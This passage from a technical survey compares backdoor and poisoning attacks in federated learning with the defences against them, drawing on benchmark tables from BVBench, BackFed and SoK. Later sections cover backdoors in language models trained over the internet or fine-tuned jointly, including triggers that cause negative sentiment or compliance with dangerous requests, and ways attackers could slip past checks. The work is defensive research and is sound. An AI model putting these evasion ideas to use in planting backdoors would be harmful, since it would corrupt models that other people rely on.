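| Vehicle | 33.3% | 73.68% | 67.31% | 83.70% | 84.69% |
| NUS-WIDE | 50.0% | 82.80% | 79.07% | 78.08% | 78.71% |

Pruning lowered attack success on every dataset, but not by much. Measured from the baseline, it removed about a third of the attacks' effect on PTB-XL, a ninth on NUS-WIDE and almost none on KU-HAR. It also lowered accuracy on three datasets, most of all on PTB-XL, where it gave the most protection.

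It also did little to restore correct predictions. On NUS-WIDE, the macro-F1 score on inputs with the trigger rose from 49% to 53%, still far below the 79% on ordinary inputs.

These are averages, so they don't show whether pruning worked better against the attacks that rely on gradients. Zhao and colleagues used one setting for all datasets and don't state the drop rate. A higher rate might have given more protection, though the batch-level study suggests it would have reduced accuracy more.

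### BVBench: noise, VFLIP and the other defences

In the next table, the first figure in each cell is attack success and the second is main-task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | Satellite | KU-HAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise | 33.6 / 41.0 | 15.7 / 40.9 | 24.4 / 14.2 | 57.2 / 82.7 | 54.4 / 75.9 |
| VFLIP | 30.6 / 18.7 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 24.4 / 5.1 | 33.6 / 22.4 | 50.0 / 41.9 |
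| VFLMonitor | 30.7 / 56.2 | 7.1 / 26.2 | 25.5 / 25.4 | 29.0 / 62.5 | 60.1 / 76.7 |
| UBD | 36.3 / 66.1 | 21.5 / 50.6 | 50.0 / 39.5 | 72.1 / 83.1 | 72.5 / 76.9 |
| GBD | 21.2 / 60.9 | 15.2 / 60.0 | 30.1 / 40.5 | 37.6 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 74.0 |
| Embedding normalisation | 32.9 / 54.7 | 13.6 / 57.5 | 48.2 / 42.6 | 73.8 / 84.7 | 54.0 / 76.7 |
| Embedding dropout | 35.8 / 68.1 | 17.2 / 27.0 | 44.8 / 47.0 | 75.4 / 84.6 | 78.4 / 78.7 |

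Adding noise weakened the attacks more than pruning did, but it also risked a larger loss of accuracy. On NUS-WIDE, noise removed most of the attacks' effect and lowered accuracy by only about two points, but on PTB-XL it cut accuracy from 42% to 14%. Zhao and colleagues note that gradients differ in size between datasets, so an amount of noise that suits one dataset may fail to protect another or ruin its accuracy. Pruning adapts better because it removes a share of the entries, however large or small the gradients are overall.

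GBD, which checks for triggers when the model is in use, reduced attack success more than pruning did on all five datasets and never lowered accuracy by more than about four points. Unlike pruning and noise, GBD and the other three defences designed for vertical training (VFLIP, VFLMonitor and UBD) need reference embeddings that the active party knows to be clean. Zhao and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic.

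The sharpest contrast with earlier results concerns VFLIP. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, designed it to find and repair embeddings that contain a trigger, so in principle it covers what sparsification misses. After training, the active party teaches a further network to predict one party's embedding from the others'. When the model is in use, the active party

1. predicts each party's embedding separately from every other party's,
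2. counts a vote against an embedding whenever it lies unusually far from a prediction,
3. removes any embedding with votes from more than half the number of parties,
4. reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain.

The method exploits a weakness of clean-label attacks. During training, the attacker adds the trigger to samples of the target class, but later adds it to samples of other classes, where it no longer matches the other parties' embeddings.

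In Cho and colleagues' own tests, VFLIP cut the average success rate of VILLAIN and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL from 84.4% to 7.57%. With four parties, one of them malicious, it lowered accuracy by about two to three points. They also tested an adaptive attacker, who added the trigger to samples of other classes in the last pass of training so that the combination would look normal. This helped the attacker only slightly against VFLIP and weakened the backdoor.

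In BVBench, VFLIP had the lowest attack success rate on KU-HAR and NUS-WIDE, but largely because it stopped the model from working. On NUS-WIDE, the attack success rate was exactly 50%, and the macro-F1 score was 41.94% with or without the trigger. A model that gave every input the same label would produce these results.

The number of parties may be part of the reason. Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with four and eight parties, while KU-HAR and Vehicle have two. The published rule removes an embedding only if it receives votes from more than half the parties. With two parties, an embedding can receive only one vote, so the rule would remove nothing. Zhao and colleagues presumably adapted it, since they report good detection on Vehicle. Even with an adapted rule, VFLIP has to reconstruct one party's features from the other's, which may be impossible if the two hold quite different information.

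Having too few parties can't be the whole explanation, because VFLIP also did badly on Satellite, where there were sixteen. It brought attack success on Satellite below 10% for three of the four classes but raised it for the most common class.

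## Is training safer when clients sparsify their own updates?

Panda and colleagues apply top-k to the average update. To save upload bandwidth, however, a system has to sparsify each update on the client, where the attacker's entries aren't ranked against anyone else's.

The server can count the entries a client sends, but it can't check that they were the client's largest, because it never receives the others. A malicious client can therefore ignore top-$k$ and send whichever $k$ entries suit its backdoor.

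A limit on the number of entries doesn't restrict the attacker much either. If clients send 1% of the entries for a network with 11 million parameters, an attacker can still change 110,000 parameters per round. F3BA's direct edits change about 1% of the weights in a layer, or fewer.

### How different masks confuse a defence

A client's mask is the set of positions it sends. Jin and colleagues argue that differing masks disrupt defences that compare updates by distance. Two honest clients may have nearly the same update but send different positions, and because the server treats missing entries as zero, their updates can look far apart.

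Suppose two honest clients have the updates (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6). The distance between them is 0.2, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. With $k = 2$ they send (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6), which are 1.2 apart and have a cosine similarity of zero. In general, if two sparse updates $a$ and $b$ have no positions in common, then

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2$$

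however similar the full updates were. Colluding attackers can send identical updates with identical masks, so Krum would tend to prefer theirs.

Rules that treat each parameter separately have a different problem. If fewer than half of the clients send an entry for some parameter, the coordinate-wise median for that parameter is zero, and the model can't learn it. The server could instead take the median over only the clients that sent something, but attackers may be a majority of those. Let $m$ be the share of malicious clients and $s$ the share of entries that each honest client sends. If honest masks were random and every attacker sent the parameter in question, the attackers' share of the senders would be about

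$$\frac{m}{m + s(1-m)}$$

If 20% of clients are malicious and honest clients choose which entries to send at random, attackers make up a third of the clients updating a targeted parameter when honest clients send half of their entries, but 96% when they send 1%. Attackers become a majority once $s$, the fraction that honest clients send, falls below 25%. Real masks aren't random, so honest clients will outnumber attackers on the parameters that most honest clients are changing. But an attacker can choose parameters that honest clients rarely change, as Neurotoxin does. Jin and colleagues also derive a bound on the attackers' share for each group of parameters.

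### SafeSparse

Jin and colleagues designed a defence for this setting, called FLARE in 2025 and renamed SafeSparse in a February 2026 version. It compares the clients' masks to find clients that send unusual sets of positions, and compares the signs of the entries to find clients that push parameters in unusual directions. Neither check depends on the size of the entries, so an attacker can't pass just by scaling down its update.

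SafeSparse reportedly protects accuracy better than existing defences, although most of the comparisons appear as curves. All of the attacks tested were untargeted, meaning they aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy. One is called "scaling", but it isn't the model-replacement backdoor that also relies on scaling. The experiments therefore don't show whether SafeSparse stops backdoors. An attacker who trains on mostly ordinary data with a few poisoned samples might well send a mask and signs that look much like an honest client's.

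The clients also sparsified very mildly, keeping 50% of their entries in the main tests and between 40% and 60% in others, although the paper cites savings of 99% as a reason to sparsify. This matters because the mask check relies on honest masks resembling each other, and two random masks that each keep half of the entries already share about half of their positions. If clients kept only 1%, random masks would share only 1% of their positions, and the check would depend entirely on honest clients agreeing about which parameters matter. Jin and colleagues write that honest masks "barely overlap", but their own measurements show significant overlap.

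### Sparsifying each update before filtering

The server can also sparsify each client's update separately after receiving it. This saves no upload bandwidth, but it gives each client its own mask, as client-side top-k does. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) use this as the first step of their defence, LASA, in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (presented at WACV 2025). They object to SparseFed's single mask because clients with unusual data may need different parameters.

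LASA drops the smallest 30% of each update by default. Then, for each layer of the network, the server

1. measures the length of every client's update to that layer,
2. measures what share of its non-zero entries are positive,
3. leaves out clients that are too far from the median on either measure,
4. averages the rest.

Sparsification is meant to make the second measure more reliable by removing tiny entries, which otherwise count as much as large ones because the measure only counts signs. For example, if a layer has five large positive entries, two large negative ones and three tiny negative ones, the positive share is 50%. If top-k drops the three tiny entries, the share rises to 71%.

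Xu and colleagues tested LASA against eight untargeted attacks with 25% malicious clients. The paper explicitly excludes backdoors. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack was 88.6% with LASA and 53.1% with plain averaging. Without an attack, both reached about 89%. SignGuard, an earlier defence that also checks the lengths and signs of updates, averaged 85.7% under attack.

Very little of LASA's success comes from sparsification, as this comparison of average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST under three of the attacks shows:

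| Parts of LASA in use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparsification only | 71.40% |
| Length filter only | 77.87% |
| Sparsification and length filter | 77.01% |
| Sign filter only | 83.05% |
| Sparsification and sign filter | 83.32% |
| Both filters | 86.16% |
| Both filters and sparsification | 86.29% |

Adding sparsification to the two filters raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. With only three runs per experiment, that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues accept that the results are comparable and defend sparsification on theoretical grounds instead. They bound the squared distance between LASA's output and the honest clients' average by

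$$2c_k\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)V + b_k C^2$$

where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, $V$ combines the variation among honest updates with limits on the lengths of honest and malicious ones, and $C$ is the limit on honest lengths. The constants $c_k$ and $b_k$ limit the shares of an update's squared length that top-k keeps and drops. Sparsification helps if the saving from a smaller $c_k$ outweighs the added error from a larger $b_k$.

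However, top-k doesn't shorten an update that already has at most $k$ non-zero entries. For such an update, $c_k$ has to be 1 and the theoretical benefit disappears. An attacker can always send an update like this, so the theorem helps least against attackers who choose their entries deliberately.

SparseFed did no better than plain averaging in the same experiments. On Fashion-MNIST its average accuracy was 52.09%, compared with 52.12% for plain averaging, and the two were nearly as close on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. This version of SparseFed probably clipped updates very loosely or not at all. In one of the attacks, malicious clients send random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a network with about 11 million parameters, such an update has a length of over 1,600, and clipping it to SparseFed's usual limit of 5 would make it almost harmless. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack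 was 44% both with and without SparseFed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how SparseFed performs with proper clipping, even against untargeted attacks.

### Compression as a warning sign

In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) propose CRAFT, a defence that uses compression to detect attackers. It relies on the idea that honest and malicious updates may change differently when the server compresses them.

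CRAFT uses a compressor called SZ2, which predicts each value from its neighbours and stores a rounded correction, keeping the error within a set limit. Clients send updates compressed in this way. The server decompresses them, rescales them and compresses them again itself, so that a malicious client can't lie about the outcome. It then describes each update by five numbers, the compression footprint:

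- the size of the error relative to the update's length
- the cosine similarity between the versions before and after compression
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of entries close to zero
- the compression ratio

The server looks for the smallest region of footprints that contains more than half of the clients. If $d_i$ is client $i$'s distance from the centre of that region, divided by the region's radius, the client gets the weight

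$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + (2d_i)^4}$$

A client at the centre has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.06. Finally, the server takes a weighted median for each parameter.

Top-k gives a weaker signal than SZ2. It leaves the surviving entries unchanged, so the relative error $r$ and the cosine similarity $c$ satisfy

$$r^2 + c^2 = 1$$

and both depend only on how much of the update's squared length lies outside the top $k$. The compression ratio hardly varies when $k$ is fixed. Shome and Eiers compared the two compressors on CIFAR-10 under ALIE, an attack whose updates stay within the normal range of honest values. With top-k keeping 1% of entries, the largest gap between honest and malicious clients on any of the five numbers was 3.7 in normalised units. With SZ2 it was 21.5. An attacker facing a top-k footprint would have little more to do than match one ratio.

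CRAFT also wouldn't transfer easily to a system in which clients send only the top 1% of their updates. Its last step takes a weighted median for each parameter, which is zero if clients with more than half of the total weight send nothing for that parameter.

In the main tests, nine of the 25 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best defence in the others. These attacks were again untargeted, and Shome and Eiers explicitly exclude backdoors. The signal was weaker when clients' data was uneven. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients' share of the total weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21% as the data became more uneven, still far below the 36% they would have in a plain average.

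Shome and Eiers argue that an attack strong enough to do much damage will probably change the footprint. That is plausible when the damage is a loss of overall accuracy, but less convincing for backdoors, since the edge-case attacks described earlier got past tight limits on the length of updates.

### Training language models over the internet

The main example of client-side top-k in large language models is *Covenant-72B*, which anyone with suitable hardware could help to train. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo method. Psyche Consilience has trained a 40-billion-parameter model using DeMo, which also relies on top-k, but the project accepted only approved participants.

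SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and applies top-k within each block. The positions therefore take fewer bits to send, but every participant, including a malicious one, can change 64 parameters in every full block of the model. The system averages the messages and applies the result without a second top-k, so unlike SparseFed, it has no step to remove entries that only one participant sent.

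Error feedback makes honest clients' messages harder to verify. Each message includes unsent parts of updates from earlier rounds, which only the client has stored. Someone who repeated the client's latest training steps on the same data still couldn't reproduce its message without those stored values.

*Covenant-72B* relies on a separate system, Gauntlet, to deal with bad contributions. In each round, a validator samples participants and measures whether their updates lower the model's loss on small batches of text. A participant whose update lowers the loss more on other data than on their assigned data gets a negative score, which discourages people from copying someone else's work. The validator combines these scores with simpler checks on all participants, keeps a ranking over time and picks the contributors for each round.

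These checks should catch participants who send junk, but a backdoored update can pass them. An attacker who trains properly on its assigned text and adds some poisoned examples would still lower the loss on ordinary text. Bhagoji and colleagues got past a similar accuracy check by combining ordinary and malicious training.

Gauntlet also scales each contribution relative to the median length, so no participant can dominate the average with a huge update. This should make plain model replacement much harder. Unlike a fixed clipping limit, the median shrinks along with honest updates, which avoids the weakness SparseFed showed late in training. But the scaling doesn't control which entries a participant sends, and an attacker can put all of its permitted length into a few of them.

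Open participation also gives attackers more information than they would have in most federated systems. Participants upload their compressed updates to online storage whose location everyone in the network can see, and they all download the selected updates to compute the next model. An attacker can therefore see exactly which parameters the others have been changing. An attacker using Neurotoxin has to guess this from the joint model's latest change, and Panda and colleagues considered it unrealistic for an attacker to see everyone's updates. However, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, so controlling many participants would cost far more than faking phones.

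The finished model scored about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on seven standard benchmarks, but these scores can't rule out a backdoor. The Neurotoxin experiments give some reason for concern, since backdoors in GPT-2 were easy to plant and slow to fade even without Neurotoxin. The clients in those experiments fine-tuned a much smaller model and sent full updates, so the result may not hold for sparse updates in a training run of this size.

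## How do the attacks and other defences fare under realistic conditions?

Besides top-k, other defences for horizontal training count how many clients agree on a change, discard updates that look unusual, or confine each client to part of the network. Like SparseFed, these defences did well in their inventors' own tests. Two benchmarks from 2025 and a study from March 2026 have since run many attacks under common conditions, and both the attacks and the defences sometimes did worse than their original papers suggest.

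### Voting on each parameter

SparseFed ranks parameters by the size of the combined change. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, have the server count votes instead. For each parameter $i$, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates, counting +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. If the total is at least a threshold $\theta$ in either direction, the server applies the average update as usual. Otherwise it applies the average with its sign reversed, so the learning rate becomes

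$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten clients and $\theta = 4$, a vote of eight to two gives a total of 6, and the parameter moves normally. A vote of six to four gives only 2, so the server moves the parameter the opposite way. Under top-k, an attacker can compete by sending large entries, but here each entry counts as one vote regardless of size. Size still affects the average, so the server needs clipping to stop a huge update from dominating a parameter that passes the vote.

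On Fashion-MNIST, with a tenth of the clients malicious, a backdoor triggered by a small plus sign worked 100% of the time under plain averaging and never with the vote. The vote lowered main-task accuracy by about half a point, to 92.9%. On handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, the vote cut the attack's success rate from over 99% to zero, but main-task accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.2%.

The threshold has to exceed the number of attackers in a round, so the method lowers accuracy more when there are more of them. In a Fashion-MNIST test with 40 clients, 40% of them malicious, and a threshold of 20, the backdoor still failed but accuracy dropped to 82.5%. If the updates from all 24 honest clients raised a parameter and those from all 16 attackers lowered it, the signs would sum to only 8, and the server would reverse a change that every honest client supported.

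Small differences in the threshold can also matter. Because voting slows training, Ozdayi and colleagues also tried turning it on only when the model had nearly converged. On the handwritten digits with $\theta = 7$, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 2% but rose to 45% by the end of training, while with $\theta = 8$ it ended at 1.4%.

### FLAME and Lockdown

FLAME, a defence from 2022, combines clustering, clipping and noise. The server compares the directions of every pair of updates, keeps the main group of updates with similar directions and discards the rest. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that median. Removing the most suspicious updates first is meant to reduce the noise needed to erase the rest of the backdoor. Like other filters, FLAME is incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation and can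 discard unusual updates from honest clients. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of clients.

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives each client a mask that marks which parameters it may train. During training, each client drops some parameters from its mask and adds others that matter more for its own data, so malicious and honest clients should end up training different parts of the network. After training, the server sets to zero any parameter that appears in too few clients' masks. With 40 clients and a threshold of 20, for example, it removes a parameter that only four attackers and eight honest clients use. Clients save computation and bandwidth because they train and send only part of the model, but the smaller network must still be able to learn the main task.

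SparseFed makes the changes to the model sparse, while Lockdown makes the model itself sparse. Lockdown's final step depends on how many clients use a parameter, so large entries don't help an attacker to pass it. An attacker might still pass by choosing a mask like the honest clients' masks, if it could build its backdoor from the parameters they share. FTA's success against SparseFed suggests that some triggers may allow this.

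### BackFed: random selection and repeated attacks

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its CIFAR-10 system has 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picks ten clients at random each round. So a round includes one attacker on average, but about a third of rounds include none. The attack starts after 2,000 honest rounds and lasts 300 rounds, and then there are another 300 honest rounds. Each attacker has its own data, poisons 20 of the 64 images in every batch and doesn't know which defence the server uses.

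The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A3FL and IBA adapt their triggers to the current joint model. A3FL optimises a small patch, while IBA trains a generator that alters each image differently, much as FTA does.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Split trigger | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
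| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

IBA got past every defence, but part of its success did not come from poisoning. Dao and colleagues report that its altered images fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers began poisoning it. The images acted as adversarial examples, so a better way of combining updates wouldn't necessarily stop them. This strengthens the suspicion that the same effect inflated FTA's result against SparseFed.

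Clipping barely affected attackers who used a fixed patch and took part repeatedly without scaling up their updates. It did stop model replacement, in which the attackers all sent scaled-up updates in a single round. In that attack, the patch worked 99.4% of the time under plain averaging and never with clipping. SparseFed already includes clipping, so repeated attacks are the better test of what top-k adds.

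Krum was the strongest defence against the fixed patch, but it let the single-round attack through 76% of the time, because the attackers' scaled-up updates resembled one another. Multi-Krum's figures overstate its effectiveness in practice, since the server in that test knew how many malicious updates each round contained.

The robust learning rate's results were unstable, although they look good in the table. In all five CIFAR-10 tests, the backdoor success rate reached 100% in at least one round. The edge-case backdoor's success rate averaged 2.8% at the end of the attack, but Dao and colleagues report a lifespan of 133 rounds above 50% afterwards, so the backdoor seems to have come back once the attackers had left.

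Voting also did far more harm to ordinary accuracy than in its inventors' tests. Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch on FEMNIST without any attackers:

| Defence | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% |
| FLAME | 72.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% |
| Krum | 68.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 54.1% |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9% |

Ozdayi and colleagues used only the ten digits, whereas this version of FEMNIST has 62 classes, including upper- and lower-case letters. When writers' characters differ more, their updates probably disagree on more parameters, and the server then reverses changes that some writers need. Slow training may also account for some of the loss.

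Dao and colleagues found that the split trigger did worse than the full patch. They attribute this to random client selection, because the attackers holding the different pieces rarely took part together. Under conditions like those in the original study, the split trigger became stronger and more durable. They also found that Neurotoxin's effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients shared training data. With different data, the attackers avoid different sets of parameters, and their combined changes are more likely to overlap with those of honest clients. They note that the original Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which could make the attack look more effective than it is.

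### Why two benchmarks disagree about FLAME

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of tests in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, combining 15 attacks with 17 defences. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, split the data evenly or unevenly among clients, and trained with two methods, which made 2,040 settings. In one method clients send an update after every gradient step, and in the other they train for longer before sending one. Every client takes part in every round.

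FLAME was among the best defences tested. The attack success rate, averaged over seven targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, was 57.9% with plain averaging, 54.5% with norm clipping and 17.9% with FLAME. Krum and Multi-Krum lowered it further, to 9.0% and 8.6%. On MNIST, the average success rate was 22.2% with FLAME and 76.7% with plain averaging.

In BackFed, by contrast, FLAME did worse than plain averaging against the fixed patch. Only 4% of the updates it removed were malicious, and it missed almost 90% of the malicious ones. Discarding honest updates gives the remaining attackers a larger share of the average, which probably explains why the defence helped them.

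How often attackers participate seems a more likely cause of the disagreement than uneven data. Both benchmarks divided the data unevenly using the same method and setting, and FLAME still held attack success to about 20% on uneven CIFAR-10 data in the test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. Attackers who take part in every round may form a recognisable group, but one attacker among ten randomly chosen clients may look no more unusual than an honest client with unusual data. BackFed's attackers also waited until the model had converged. The implementations could differ too, and Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings.

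The simplest backdoor attack, an ordinary patch with no attempt to disguise the update, did best in the larger benchmark. It succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, compared with 41% for edge-case attacks and 26% for Neurotoxin. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the patch adapts well to different systems because it has few settings to tune. The comparison is unfair to Neurotoxin, though, because the attackers never leave, so the benchmark doesn't measure how long its backdoor lasts without them.

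Neither benchmark reports results for SparseFed, Lockdown or any other defence based on sparsification. BVBench, which includes gradient pruning, covers only vertical training.

### Do production systems blunt these attacks?

Even BackFed's random selection may give attackers an unrealistic advantage, since in a system of a million phones they would have to control 100,000. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research had exaggerated the threat to production systems. They expected an attacker to control well under 1% of clients in very large systems, and found that simple, lightweight defences such as limiting the length of updates were highly effective at that level. However, they concentrated on untargeted attacks, which tend to need more malicious clients than backdoors do.

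In March 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied a similar argument to backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They object to studies that guarantee attackers a place in every round. They calculate that if ten of 100 clients are selected per round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 for a 99% chance of having at least four in a round. (They seem to have treated the ten picks as independent. If no client can be picked twice in a round, the answer is 69.) They also calculate that a client has only a 0.001% chance of being selected in five particular rounds in a row.

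These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because few backdoors need four attackers per round or five rounds in a row from the same client. If an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of them is about 13%. A single malicious client would take part in about 200 of 2,000 rounds, and Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors with an attacker who took part at about the same rate, once every ten rounds.

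A large phone system dilutes the attacker's updates much more. Suppose 100 of a million phones are malicious and the server picks 1,000 phones per round. One of the malicious phones would take part in about every tenth round, or about 500 times in 5,000 rounds, but its update would make up only a thousandth of the average. The attacker would have to multiply its update by about 1,000 to overcome this by model replacement, and clipping would stop that. Dilution probably protects the model in such a system more than the rarity of attackers does.

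### What remained of the attacks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. They simulated 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. The server chose ten clients at random each round and used plain averaging without a defence. Clients had uneven data, different amounts of computing power and connections that sometimes failed. Because an attack can look strong in the final round by luck, they averaged each attack's success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it varied.

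They present the results as curves. Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to 100% on many datasets. Under the more practical conditions, the outcome depended much more on the attack and the dataset:

- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective at every share of malicious clients, while the split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse.
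- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the split trigger did well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.

Having more attackers didn't always make the attack stronger. The weak results for model replacement are hard to interpret because Chen, Zhao and colleagues say they excluded scaling, and without scaling the attack is little more than data poisoning.

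The Texas100 result supports the main reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that a well-chosen backdoor needs few attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01% of the clients for their Reddit backdoor, although they scaled up their updates and the server didn't clip them. Edge-case attacks can work without scaling, so the most worrying attacker is one who uses a rare trigger and can take part repeatedly. Neither the 2022 study nor the 2026 one shows that production systems are safe from such an attacker.

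Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, and only three of them (IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower) offer a specific defence against poisoning, such as Krum or Bulyan. None lists sparsification as a defence. However, 12 of the 14 support differential privacy, which may give some protection because it normally includes clipping and noise. Five of the nine industrial platforms don't offer secure aggregation, so their servers could inspect individual updates.

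### Jointly fine-tuned language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt a language model to text they can't share. These groups have few clients, so diluting a malicious update with honest ones gives little protection.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients that fine-tuned LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The clients used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. For LLaMA2, this reduces trainable parameters from 6.7 billion to 16.8 million. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds. Up to four were malicious and multiplied their updates by 1.2.

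One of the attackers' goals was to make the model respond with negative sentiment whenever a trigger appeared. On LLaMA2, five versions of the attack succeeded between 44% and 92% of the time under plain averaging. FLAME made little difference, and the attacks still succeeded between 49% and 88% of the time. It caught only 19% of the malicious updates, averaged over the five attacks, and removed about half of the honest ones. FreqFed, which tries to identify attackers from the frequency patterns of their updates, did no better.

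FedGraph, the defence that Chen, Xu and colleagues propose, assumes that malicious clients agree with each other too closely. In their tests, honest clients with different data sent widely varying updates, while the attackers' shared goal made theirs similar. In each round, the server

1. links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8,
2. describes each client by its number of links, its average closeness to the others and how often it lies on the shortest path between two of them,
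3. groups clients with similar descriptions and discards those outside the majority group.

This defence cut the success rate of all five negative-sentiment attacks on LLaMA2 to zero. It caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and removed 2.3% of the honest ones.

According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%, but some of the paper's results are higher. Against FedGraph, attacks meant to make the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews still succeeded 29% to 50% of the time. Much of this may be ordinary error, because the rate was 30% to 50% even without the trigger. Similarly, under plain averaging, attacks meant to make LLaMA2 answer dangerous requests succeeded 43% to 57% of the time with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The poisoned training had weakened the model's safeguards in general, which is more damaging than a backdoor but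 easier to notice.

The models may also have worked poorly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and good models of this size usually score in the single or low double digits on ordinary English. Chen, Xu and colleagues report perplexities of 353 with FedGraph, over 100,000 with FLAME and over 250,000 with plain averaging. Either the training had badly damaged the models or the test was unusual. Differential privacy with heavy noise stopped all five negative-sentiment attacks, but the model then produced gibberish.

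FedGraph's central assumption, that malicious updates resemble one another, might not hold against a more careful attacker. A lone attacker sends only one update, so there is no other malicious update for it to resemble. Several attackers could vary their data or training to make their updates less similar. Dao and colleagues found that malicious clients with different data send updates that point in different directions.

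BackFed also includes two language tests, one with Reddit posts and one with tweets. Model replacement succeeded more than 95% of the time in both, and the backdoors lasted through 200 further rounds without an attack. But a tenth of the clients were malicious, which for the tweets would mean about 66,000 accounts, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible. In a group of ten organisations, though, one dishonest member would make up the same share.

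The main comparison in *FedGraph* doesn't include top-k, and the effect of top-k on LoRA updates is hard to predict. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, so an attacker may have to change many of the same ones as honest clients. Top-k would then be less able to separate the attacker's changes from theirs.
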